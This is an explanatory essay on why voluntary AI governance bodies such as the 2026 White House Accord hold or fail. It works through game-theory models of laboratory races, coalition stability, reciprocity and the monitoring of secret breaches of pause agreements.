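# The stability of AI governance bodies that rely on voluntary compliance

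## What voluntary governance bodies are and how they fail

A voluntary governance body is a group of states or companies that agrees on rules for its members but cannot enforce them. The members may have signed a treaty, a code of conduct or a single page of promises, but the body works only as long as they choose to cooperate. Most bodies that try to govern advanced artificial intelligence (AI) across companies or borders are voluntary.

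On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI met President Trump and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page commitment to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight of their most capable models. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the document contains no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of checking compliance. Several of the six companies compete for the same customers, so one may be tempted to break its commitment if the controls delay a product and it suspects a rival of skipping them. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". A more general explanation of why members keep such commitments starts with what each gains and loses by complying, and with the kind of body they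 have set up.

### Four forms of voluntary body

Voluntary bodies differ in who makes the decisions and in what anyone can do to a member that ignores them.

The loosest form is the joint pledge, in which members sign a common text and each decides for itself what the text requires. A pledge has no staff, no vote, and nobody to receive complaints. The White House Accord is mostly a joint pledge, although the signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which would move them towards the second form.

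The second form is the industry forum, a standing association of companies. Members decide together, usually through a board or working groups, and a small staff can collect information and draft standards. The heaviest sanction is normally expulsion, which hurts a company only as much as membership was worth to it. One example is the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose member companies screen orders for synthetic DNA to keep dangerous sequences from people who might misuse them. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of models for governing AI, cites the consortium among the more successful cases of soft law, meaning norms that lack the precision and force of legal rules.

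The members of a consensus-based international organisation are governments, and a decision passes when none of them objects. These organisations vary in legal form. *International AI Institutions* distinguishes formal organisations with a founding charter, such as the World Health Organization, from secretariats that only support a treaty and from informal groups such as the G7 and G20. Some formal organisations decide by majority, but a majority vote does not by itself give them the power to compel their members. The UN General Assembly can outvote a powerful state, but that state can ignore most of the resulting resolutions because they are recommendations.

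A confederation, the most integrated type of voluntary body, is a lasting union of sovereign states. Its central body may handle defence, foreign policy or trade, but it acts through the member governments rather than directly on their citizens. Under the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, Congress could ask the states for money but could not tax anyone.

Voluntary governance bodies range from pledges to confederations. Those closer to confederations have much more power to make decisions, but even a confederation with a treasury and ambassadors has hardly any more power than a one-page pledge to make its members comply.

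### Binding and enforceable

People often use "voluntary" to mean "not legally binding", which confuses whether a text is binding with whether it is enforceable. A text is binding if it creates a legal duty, and enforceable if somebody can detect a breach and make the violator stop or pay.

A treaty can be binding without being reliably enforced. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 legally bars its parties from developing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

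A promise with no legal force of its own can also acquire some through other law. In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the Biden White House. Many commentators called them unenforceable, but *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, argues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against companies that mislead consumers. If a company publicly promises to test its models and then does not, the FTC can bring a case over the misleading promise even though no law required the testing. The agency had already brought such cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow two voluntary programmes for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. It also reads a promise as a reasonable consumer would, so vague wording does not always protect the company.

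This route has limits. Kelley Drye concedes that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so judges have ruled on few of them. The FTC also polices whether a company's public statements are true, not whether its models are safe, and it has less to attack if the company openly withdraws a promise. The wording of a promise matters too, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out. Its writer negotiated security agreements at the government's Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments. By law, a CFIUS agreement must be effective, verifiable, and open to monitoring and enforcement. The signatories of the White House Accord used "will" only for their plan to hold meetings. For the controls, they wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt them, which nobody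 can show to be false.

Courts offer another route. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) says voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including companies that never signed. Someone suing an AI developer for carelessness could then cite the pledge as evidence of what careful developers do. Neither route gives the voluntary body any power, because a regulator or plaintiff has to decide to act and may have other priorities. The FTC opened an investigation of several AI companies in 2026, but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its subject as possible unfair or deceptive practices in general, not compliance with the accord.

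### Free riding and the four payoffs

When no one can force members to comply, their compliance depends on whether it benefits them. The standard difficulty is free riding, in which a member benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself.

Suppose six companies agree to hold off on a risky kind of training run. Each company that complies makes an accident less likely, which is worth 1 unit to each of the six, including itself. It also loses 3 units in time and customers. If all six comply, each gains 6 units from the added safety and loses 3, so it comes out 3 ahead. If one company breaks the agreement while the others keep it, that company gains 5 units and loses nothing.

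| | The other five keep the deal | The other five break it |
|---|---|---|
| **This company keeps it** | C = 6 − 3 = 3 | S = 1 − 3 = −2 |
| **This company breaks it** | T = 5 | R = 0 |

T is the payoff for breaking the deal while others keep it, C the payoff when all keep it, R the payoff when all race, and S the payoff for keeping the deal while others break it. Here T > C > R > S, which makes the situation a prisoners' dilemma.

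The ordering produces a race because each company does better by breaking the deal, whatever the others do. If the others comply, breaking the deal gives it 5 and keeping it gives 3. If they cheat, breaking gives 0 and keeping gives −2. All six companies can reason this way, and if they do, each ends up with 0 when it could have had 3.

A company can have two motives to race. Because T exceeds C, it can profit by exploiting its rivals' restraint. Because R exceeds S, even a company with no wish to exploit anyone has reason to race, since it fears being the only one to hold back. Good intentions remove only the first motive. The dilemma does not depend on the exact numbers in the example. It arises whenever a company gives up more by holding back than its own share of the benefit, but less than the benefit to the whole group.

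It is debatable whether real AI developers face this ordering. If customers abandoned companies that broke safety promises, C might exceed T, and each company would comply as long as it expected the others to. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which companies need reliable information about one another more than they need punishment. If an unrestrained race were so dangerous that holding back alone was better than joining it, S would exceed R. Some companies would then hold back even if the rest did not, though each would prefer that another company did so instead.

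The public record from September 2026 fits the prisoners' dilemma at least as well as the alternatives. About two weeks before the signing, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for slower development of new models until safeguards caught up. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed. Their statements suggest that all three prefer joint restraint to a race, so that C exceeds R, but do not show that any of them would pass up an advantage if the others slowed down. Amodei also argued that regulating every American frontier developer would work best, which is what a company would want if it doubted that a pledge could hold. The CFIUS negotiator's main objection to the accord was that it did not change the signatories' commercial incentives, so the payoffs in the table were the same after the signing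 as before.

The table describes a single choice, but companies and governments deal with one another repeatedly. A member that expects its rivals to respond to a breach has another reason to comply, which the table's four numbers don't include.

### Stall, hollowing out and collapse

A voluntary body can fail by stalling, which means that it continues to exist but can no longer make important decisions. Delegates keep meeting, and the same substantive proposals return to the agenda year after year. Members agree only on matters such as the budget, the next chair or the date of the next session. Those who want action begin to negotiate elsewhere.

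Hollowing out, in which members weaken or ignore their commitments, is harder to see because the membership list and the calendar still look normal. To detect it, an observer has to compare successive versions of the text, looking for deadlines that have slipped or a "will" that has become a "should", and then compare the text with what members do, which requires information the members usually control. In December 2026, the accord's signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These deadlines give outsiders a little to check, and missing one would be an early sign of hollowing out. Hiring an auditor on time and then refusing it access to the models would be another, but few people outside the company would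 learn of it.

A governance body collapses when its members dissolve or abandon it, or when it loses members it cannot function without. Members may give formal notice of withdrawal, or they may only stop paying contributions and calling meetings. Which members leave matters more than how many. The State Union of Serbia and Montenegro, a confederation of two members, ended in June 2006 when Montenegro declared independence, whereas a large organisation may lose several small members and carry on much as before.

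Depth is a better measure of success than survival, since a body can last for decades because it asks very little of its members. An agreement's depth is how far it makes members depart from what they would have done without it. High compliance can be weak evidence of depth, because members may have agreed to things they were already doing or had already promised. Kelley Drye noted that some of the 2023 commitments described practices already common among the companies that made them. Similarly, Eastland reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to use independent evaluators before they signed the 2026 accord.

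Depth is difficult to measure, though, because it depends on what a company would have done without the commitment. A promise to keep an existing safety team appears to change nothing when the company makes it, but the commitment is deeper than it appears if it stops the company from cutting the team two years later under competitive pressure.

### Why governments and companies choose weak bodies

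Governments and companies keep founding weak bodies despite their obvious defects. One reason is that governments want to protect their sovereignty. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, explains why the two leading AI powers resist binding rules. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no incentive to accept international limits. China cannot accept verification that would give outsiders access to confidential training processes and model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. That leaves mostly transparency, risk classification and voluntary restraint. Companies similarly want to protect their autonomy. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the White House Accord lets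 AI developers define the scope and scale of their own oversight, which is presumably part of its appeal to them.

Speed is another reason. The accord came out of a White House meeting of nearly two hours, while a treaty can take years to negotiate and ratify. In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, the journalist David Sanger (2026) traces both the 2023 and the 2026 pledges to the belief that federal regulation could not keep up with new models. Small clubs of like-minded governments can also agree faster than large organisations. But acting on an agreement can take longer than reaching it. The accord's signatories gave themselves four months after the signing to put minimum internal standards in place.

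Uncertainty about the risk also leads to vague commitments, because governments struggle to write a precise prohibition when experts disagree about what is dangerous, and members prefer loose wording when they cannot tell how burdensome a promise will become. Almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments preceded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, according to a critic whom *International AI Institutions* cites, and scientists still agree much less about some AI risks than about climate change. Wilkinson and colleagues add that governments disagree radically about how important AI will be, so they participate with different budgets and degrees of seriousness.

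Finally, founders often hope to make the rules binding later. Norm-setting bodies can prepare for stricter regimes by helping governments find compromises, and the accord's signatories wrote that it may make sense "over time" to turn their steps into law. But a new administration can undo such rules. Ben Buchanan, who helped draft the 2023 commitments, told Sanger that the Biden administration knew voluntary pledges would not be enough and therefore followed them with an executive order. Trump overrode that order after taking office.

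Critics suspect that pledges can also serve to delay regulation. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, called the accord an agreement "not to be regulated". Wilkinson and colleagues expect binding international rules to come, if at all, after a serious AI crisis, as new nuclear safety rules followed the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. They also find that governments respond to crises better when institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist. On that view, a weak body that constrains nobody could still be worth keeping if it builds some of this capacity before a crisis.

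Until its rules become binding, a voluntary body reaches only those who agree to take part. A writer for the online law journal Just Security raised this objection to a June 2026 executive order that set up voluntary government review of advanced models before release. Only laboratories already inclined to cooperate do so, while the government most needs to reach developers that would rather avoid review.

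## Who joins, who stays out and how large a stable group can be

The earlier example assumed that all six companies had already made a deal. In practice, each company or government first decides whether to join, and it may do better by staying out and enjoying the safety that others provide. A stable coalition is a group that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Economists developed this test while studying cartels, then applied it to environmental treaties, which nobody can force a government to sign.

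### The test of internal and external stability

Members of a cartel hold back production to raise the price. Firms outside the cartel sell at the same high price without holding back, so they earn more than the members. The economist George Stigler wrote in 1950 that someone promoting a merger could expect "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation" from other firms. This seemed to mean that cartels would fall apart as members left to earn more outside.

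d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, pointed out that a departure also changes the price. A smaller cartel holds back less, the price drops, and the firm that left may end up worse off than before. Let M(k) be what each member earns when the group has k members, and O(k) what each outsider earns. The group has to pass two tests:

- It is internally stable if M(k) ≥ O(k − 1), so that a member earns at least as much as it would outside a group with one member fewer.
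- It is externally stable if O(k) ≥ M(k + 1), so that an outsider earns at least as much as it would inside a group with one member more.

An industry with a finite number of identical firms always has a stable cartel. The proof starts with a cartel of one and adds firms for as long as joining pays. When no other firm wants to join, the cartel is stable, because the last firm to enter gained by entering and has no reason to leave. But the stable cartel can be small. In a numerical example, it has three members in any industry of four or more firms, so it includes 75% of the firms in an industry of four but only 3% in an industry of a hundred.

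Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco (1993) and Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) applied the test to treaties. In their models, treaty members set their pollution levels jointly, and every other country sets its own. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, a 2026 review by Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, reports that both works found that stable groups typically have two or three countries. In a 2006 model with commonly used cost and benefit curves, a stable group had at most four members, however many countries there were.

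### Six laboratories

A simple version with six AI laboratories produces the same result. A laboratory that restrains itself loses c and makes each of the six, itself included, safer by an amount worth b. Since c is larger than b, no laboratory would restrain itself alone. A group of k laboratories that decides together counts the benefit to all its members, so one laboratory's restraint is worth k × b to the group. The members restrain themselves only if k × b is at least c. Each member then gains k × b − c, and each outsider gains k × b. If the group is too small, no laboratory restrains itself and all six gain 0.

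The stable size is the smallest whole number that is at least c/b. If a member leaves a group of that size, the others no longer find restraint worthwhile, and everyone's payoff, including the leaver's, falls to 0. In any larger group the others carry on, so the leaver saves c and loses only b. An outsider would give up c to gain b by joining a group that already works, so it stays out.

With b = 1 and c = 2.5, the ratio is 2.5 and the stable size is three.

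| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves would get | Each outsider gets | Total for all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4 | 5 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 5 | – | 21 |

Three laboratories join and net 0.5 each, while the three outsiders get 3 each. The total of 10.5 is half of what all six could have had. The test does not determine which three join, and every laboratory would rather be an outsider. If four wait for another to join first, the group never reaches three and nothing happens.

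### Why broad agreements tend to gain little

Raising the cost of restraint makes the stable group larger, which looks like good news until one adds up the gains.

| Cost of restraint (c) | Stable size | Total gain at that size | Total gain if all six joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 9 | 27 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 10.5 | 21 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| 4.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 9 |
| 5.5 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

At a cost of 5.5, all six laboratories join and stay. They stay because restraint is barely worthwhile even for the whole group, so a single departure would end restraint altogether. For the same reason, full membership brings only 3 units in total. At a cost of 1.5, full membership would bring 27 units, but four of the six laboratories stay out.

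Barrett's result for treaties is that broad participation is stable mainly when it achieves little more than countries would have done anyway. When many countries share a resource, his self-enforcing agreements hardly improve on having no agreement.

An agreement can also gain broad membership without changing what its members do. If c is below b, all six will sign, but they would have followed the rule anyway.

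Stricter rules alone cannot solve the problem. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that tightening the emission limits in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, would not by itself have made a new treaty more effective. A treaty has to give countries a reason to take part as well as a reason to comply. In the six-laboratory example, the rule itself gives the fourth laboratory no reason to join.

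### How much depends on the assumptions

The number of players matters a great deal. If there are only two laboratories, with b = 1 and c = 1.5, both join, because a laboratory that left would have nobody to free ride on. If there are three, two still join, but the third can benefit from their restraint without restraining itself. *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, by Barrett, calls this jump from two players to three a "huge qualitative difference" and says regional problems are easier than global ones partly because fewer countries share them. AI has few frontier developers and two leading national powers, so a group of three or four is a much larger part of the field than it would be among 190 countries, though that advantage shrinks if newcomers catch up.

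Real players are also unequal. Grabisch and colleagues cite a 2013 model in which large stable groups form only if they include countries that profit a lot from polluting and suffer little from the damage. Those countries contribute little after joining, so emissions hardly fall. In AI, one missing frontier developer could matter more than several small companies that signed. But inequality sometimes helps. A laboratory would hold back without any agreement if it had so much to lose from an accident that its own benefit exceeded 2.5.

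Members could try paying outsiders to join. In the example with c = 2.5, the three members each get 0.5, and a fourth member would raise that to 1.5. If each of the three gave the newcomer 0.5, they would keep 1.0 each, and the newcomer would get 3, as much as it had outside. But each of the three payers could then leave and get 3 as well. Keeping all four in would take 12 units, and the group has only 6. Side payments therefore work only if the payers have some other reason to stay, and Barrett finds that on their own they have virtually no effect on what a self-enforcing treaty can sustain.

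When members of an agreement meet repeatedly, they can punish those who leave or cheat, but only with punishments they would actually carry out. In the second of Barrett's 1994 models, countries meet repeatedly and cannot rely on a threat that they would all prefer to drop when the time came. With many countries, the outcome was about as discouraging as in his first model. Other repeated models are more hopeful. Grabisch and colleagues describe one from 2021 in which countries cannot make long-term commitments but can discuss what reopening negotiations would lead to, and an effective agreement can emerge.

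Foresight may be the most important of these assumptions. The basic test assumes that a member considering leaving expects everyone else to stay. In a group of six with c = 2.5, a laboratory gets 3.5 as a member and 5 if it leaves and the other five carry on. But a group of five is not stable either. If the laboratory expects others to follow it out until only three remain, it expects to end up with 3 and should stay. It should also stay if it expects the whole agreement to collapse, which would leave it with 0. Full membership can therefore hold among selfish laboratories that look several moves ahead and expect further departures, but it can fail if they expect the others to stay. A threat to dissolve the whole group is hard to believe, though, since the remaining five would still gain 2.5 each by continuing.

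### Games in which everyone may join

So far we have assumed that each laboratory's restraint adds the same amount of safety, whatever the others do. But with some dangers, a single careless laboratory can cause a disaster that hits everyone. Safety then depends on the least careful laboratory, a situation game theorists call a weakest-link game.

Suppose each of the six laboratories gets 6 units if all six hold back and nothing if even one does not. A laboratory still gives up 2.5 units by holding back. When all six hold back, each nets 3.5. A laboratory that broke away would get 0, so none wants to leave and full membership is stable. But it is also stable for all six to race, because a laboratory that held back while the others raced would lose 2.5 and gain nothing.

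Which of the two outcomes occurs depends on how confident each laboratory is that the others will hold back. A laboratory should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 42% chance that all five others will, since 2.5 divided by 6 is about 0.42. If it treats their decisions as independent, it needs to be about 84% sure of each one. With twenty laboratories and the same payoffs, it would need to be over 95% sure of each. A large weakest-link agreement has no free riders, but it can collapse if members doubt even a few of the others.

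Membership can also become more attractive as the group grows, which produces a tipping point. In the original example, each member's restraint adds 1 unit whatever the others do. If members also keep their restraint whatever the size of the group, joining leaves a laboratory 1.5 units worse off on balance. Suppose each member also gains 0.4 for every other member, perhaps because members accept one another's safety tests and share customers who insist on them. With three others inside, a laboratory would gain 1.2, which is less than the 1.5 it would lose, so it stays out. With four inside, it would gain 1.6, so it joins. Either every laboratory joins or none does, and the organisers need to get the first five to join together.

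Treaty designers can deliberately create a tipping point, as those of the Montreal Protocol did by restricting trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members. Barrett warns that such cases don't show that cooperation is easy. Joining may resemble a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what the others do, while the underlying problem remains a prisoners' dilemma. A country that joined to avoid the trade restrictions still has a reason to do less than the treaty requires.

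### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. The model includes no agreement between teams, but it helps to show what an agreement would have to overcome. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

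A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/µ. With enmity e, winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e to the team, so it gains x × s × e/µ. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams, so it loses x/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = µ/(e × n), up to a limit of 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A higher µ increases it, because skill then matters more to who wins and cutting safety improves a team's chances less.

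The formulas for better-informed teams are longer. The table shows the results of all of them for µ = 2, which means the range of skill is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
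| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

*Probability of disaster*

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every row, and halving enmity lowers it or leaves it at zero. Risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to go faster, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Teams that know everyone's capability are sometimes safer than teams that know only their own.

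Extra teams can instead reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. This is because only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. At µ = 10 and full enmity, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

Each team in the model chooses its safety level once and cannot make its restraint depend on a rival's, so the model is not a case against openness between laboratories. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that a one-off race leaves out who observes whom and how rivals respond. In their model, two firms advance step by step and can stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they race only up to a definite limit. If the news arrives slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. Knowing that a rival has stopped can therefore reduce the danger,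 even though knowing its strength can raise it.

### Which game fits AI

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, classifies AI development as a prisoners' dilemma with many players. Judging by the newer models, it could also be a different game, depending on how dangerous the players think the race is and how much they expect the winner to take.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a two-player race game. The paper's figures imply that two players who always develop safely get 59 points each, and a safe player facing an unsafe one gets 5.4. An unsafe player facing a safe one gets 121.6 if no disaster occurs, and two unsafe players get 68 each. Let p be the probability that unsafe development ends in disaster and wipes out a player's points.

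- Below p = 0.13, two unsafe players do better than two safe ones, so the players have no reason to want an agreement.
- From there to about 0.52 they face a prisoners' dilemma.
- Between 0.52 and 0.92 they face an assurance game, so each will be safe if it expects the other to be.
- Above 0.92 a player should be safe whatever the other does.

These thresholds come from one artificial game, and players who can respond to each other's moves may do better. But as a general rule, mutual safety first becomes stable when p reaches 1 minus the ratio of the payoff from mutual safety to the lone racer's payoff if nothing goes wrong. If racing alone promised ten times as much as mutual safety, p would have to reach 90%. Belief in a huge prize for the winner is therefore dangerous in itself. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), this belief could push officials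 to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind a rival.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same progression in a richer model. Two firms continuously choose their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. The paper mainly studies equilibria in which firms respond to the current state of the race. Among these, racing is the only equilibrium when the hazard is low, racing and mutual slowing are both possible when it is intermediate, and only mutual slowing is possible when it is high. Faster safety research and more patient firms make slowing easier to sustain. The firms consider only their own lost profits, and would slow down more readily if they also cared about harm to everyone else.

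Trust matters in the middle range. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm suspects its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. If trust is low enough, both firms race to disaster even though each would stop if the other did. At intermediate trust they may stop immediately or never, and at high trust they almost always stop. Public remarks by AI executives fit this model. When asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce a pause. Such remarks are not binding, and neither were the executives' statements that September.

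Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic about a pledge among companies. In his starting scenario, three laboratories race through the last stage of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, which he treats as the top of a range. Two laboratories would race less hard, and the chance would be 53%. Four or five would go as fast as they could, and it would be 81%. With three laboratories, the chance would fall to 12% if speed no longer affected who won the prize, and to 6% under a common rule that set one pace for all of them.

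The laboratories would not keep to that common pace under a voluntary pledge. In Gan's model, laboratories acting together would accept another month of delay if it lowered their accumulated risk by 0.25 percentage points, but a racing laboratory acting alone would require a reduction of 8.3 points. It bears only a third of the extra danger it causes and keeps the whole advantage of arriving early. If one laboratory slows down by itself, its rivals slow only part of the way. The White House Accord does not address speed, so in the model the race stays as fast as before. These numbers are illustrative, because Gan takes the racing speed and the relative size of the prize as given, then adjusts how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning until the model reproduces that speed. The model therefore cannot establish how much the contest drives real laboratories.

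The small number of leading powers makes a stable agreement among governments easier. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that, in a two-country model, a mutual pause can benefit both sides and hold if monitoring is cheap enough, although mutual racing remains an equilibrium. In a simpler model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a two-sided agreement is more stable the more it reduces the chance of catastrophe, and less stable the more a country improves its odds of winning by breaking it first.

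Both quantities are matters of judgement, and the players may judge them differently. A laboratory that puts the danger at 60% and one that puts it at 10% can have different incentives under the same draft agreement. The first would comply if it trusted the second to do so, but the second has no incentive to comply. Where one defector can undo everyone's benefit, a single leading developer that confidently doubts the danger is enough to make the others race.

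## Whether members keep their promises

A company or government that joins an agreement still has to decide whether to keep its promises. In the earlier six-company table, a company that faced this choice only once would break the deal. Repeated dealings can make the deal worth keeping, but only under certain conditions.

### Reciprocity and its threshold

Reciprocity means that members cooperate only with those that cooperate with them. Its harshest form, which game theorists call a grim trigger, ends cooperation for good after one breach. Whether this threat works depends on how much a member cares about the future. This is measured by δ, the weight a member gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. If δ is 0.9, the later payoff is worth 90% as much. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any doubt that there will be a next round.

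A member that always complies receives C in every round, which is worth C/(1 − δ) in total. A member that breaches receives T once and R in every later round, which is worth T + δR/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With T = 3.2, C = 2.5 and R = 1.0, a breach gains 0.7 in the first round and loses 1.5 in every round after that. The threshold is 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32. In the six-company table it is 2/5, or 0.4, if a single breach ends the deal for everyone. Both thresholds are low, so members don't need much patience to comply. A government that expects to face the same rival for decades is well above them, but a start-up that thinks it has a three-in-four chance of going bankrupt before the next round is below them.

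A round lasts as long as it takes the others to notice a breach and respond. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives an equivalent condition from a model with a detection lag, during which a state can cheat without facing a response. Punishment deters cheating less when the lag is longer. But at a discount rate of 10% a year, a member with the payoffs above would still comply even if the others took eleven years to respond.

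The condition is so lenient because this kind of model assumes that a breach brings in extra income only until the others respond. That may not be true of AI. If a few months of secret progress put a developer permanently ahead, the punishment would come too late, however patient the developer was.

### Threats that hurt the members carrying them out

A threat to end cooperation after a breach is as hard to believe as a threat to dissolve a group after one member leaves. If one of the six companies breaches, the other five each get 2 per round if they keep cooperating and 0 if they race. The threat is consistent in a narrow sense, because none of the five would want to hold back alone while the rest raced. But the five can talk to one another, and together they would rather complain and keep cooperating.

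The violator can also apologise and propose a fresh start, which economists call renegotiation and which would give all six companies 3 per round again. If everyone expects renegotiation to succeed, the threat deters nobody, because a violator collects T in one round and C in all the others. Barrett's repeated treaty model ruled out such threats, which is one reason its results were so discouraging.

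A punishment can survive renegotiation if the members that impose it gain from it. Suppose two members have the payoffs above, with S = 0.6, and a violator must hold back alone for one round before cooperation resumes. The wronged member gets 3.2 in the punishment round, more than the 2.5 it would get by forgiving at once. The violator accepts 0.6 in that round to regain 2.5 in later rounds. A member that breaches gains 0.7 now and loses 1.9 one round later, so members comply if δ is at least 0.7/1.9, or about 0.37, which is only slightly stricter than the grim trigger's 0.32.

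Under such a rule, an AI developer that cheated might have to stop training while its rivals caught up. The developer would have to accept the penalty, and its rivals would need a way to check that it had stopped.

### Why a long future makes bargaining harder

Members have to agree on a deal before they can keep it. In Fearon's model, two states choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better. They hold out until one concedes, then play a repeated prisoners' dilemma in which each can keep or break the deal.

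When states expect to deal with each other for longer, an agreement is easier to enforce because a violator has more to lose. But they also hold out longer for better terms, because the winner will enjoy those terms for longer and a year's delay matters less to both. Suppose two states must choose between splitting a benefit of one unit a year 60–40 or 40–60, and each loses half a unit a year until they agree. If neither concedes at once, the expected delay is about 1.1 years at a discount rate of 10% and 2.2 years at 5%, which gives the future more weight. If the possible splits are 80–20 and 20–80, the expected delay at 10% rises to 4.3 years.

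Lopsided deals are also harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms has more reason to cheat. A pause in AI development that preserved the leader's advantage could look lopsided to a state that was behind.

If the states expect that neither deal would hold, they have no reason to bargain seriously, since either can concede without intending to comply. Quick agreement can therefore be a bad sign. The White House Accord came out of a single meeting, which may be because the companies did not expect its terms to constrain them, or because they had little to disagree about.

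### A secret advance and the time to answer it

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models a breach that a country can hide and that could put it ahead. A leading country and a follower six months behind agree to pause work on more capable AI but continue safety research. Gan assumes that each government values survival at 1 and sole control of the technology at 4, and expects to get half of that control after an open race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Subtracting the costs of development and of pausing gives the payoffs of 3.2, 2.5, 1.0 and 0.6.

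Suppose one country secretly resumes development. The other has a response window of w months to restart its own programme before it loses its position. Monitors discover a secret programme at an average rate of m findings a month, so the chance that they discover it in time is 1 − e^(−m × w). If they do, the other country restarts and both get the racing payoff, 1.0; otherwise, the cheating country gets 3.2.

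Compliance is worth at least as much as this gamble if

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

This is the deterrence floor. With Gan's payoffs, ξ is about 0.383. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, so the leader has 12 months to respond and m must be at least 0.032. At that minimum, the monitors have a 32% chance of discovering a secret advance in time. That chance matches the reciprocity threshold because both conditions compare the same gain from cheating with the same loss, with the chance of discovery replacing patience.

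With a 32% chance of discovery, a secret advance would still succeed 68% of the time. Deterrence works here because members do not gain from cheating on average. A government would need six times as much monitoring to cut the success rate to 10%.

Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement compared with a race but loses 27 × m to monitoring, so neither will accept m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The minimum m needed to deter cheating reaches this limit when the response window is 6.89 months. If the window is any shorter, each country would lose more to the monitoring needed to deter cheating than it gains from the agreement.

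The window also shrinks during the pause. Both countries keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so the later the follower cheats, the faster it catches up. Catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, when the agreement stops being supportable.

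| Cost of monitoring | Shortest workable window | Last supportable month if a country can restart at once | If restarting takes 1 month | If restarting takes 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
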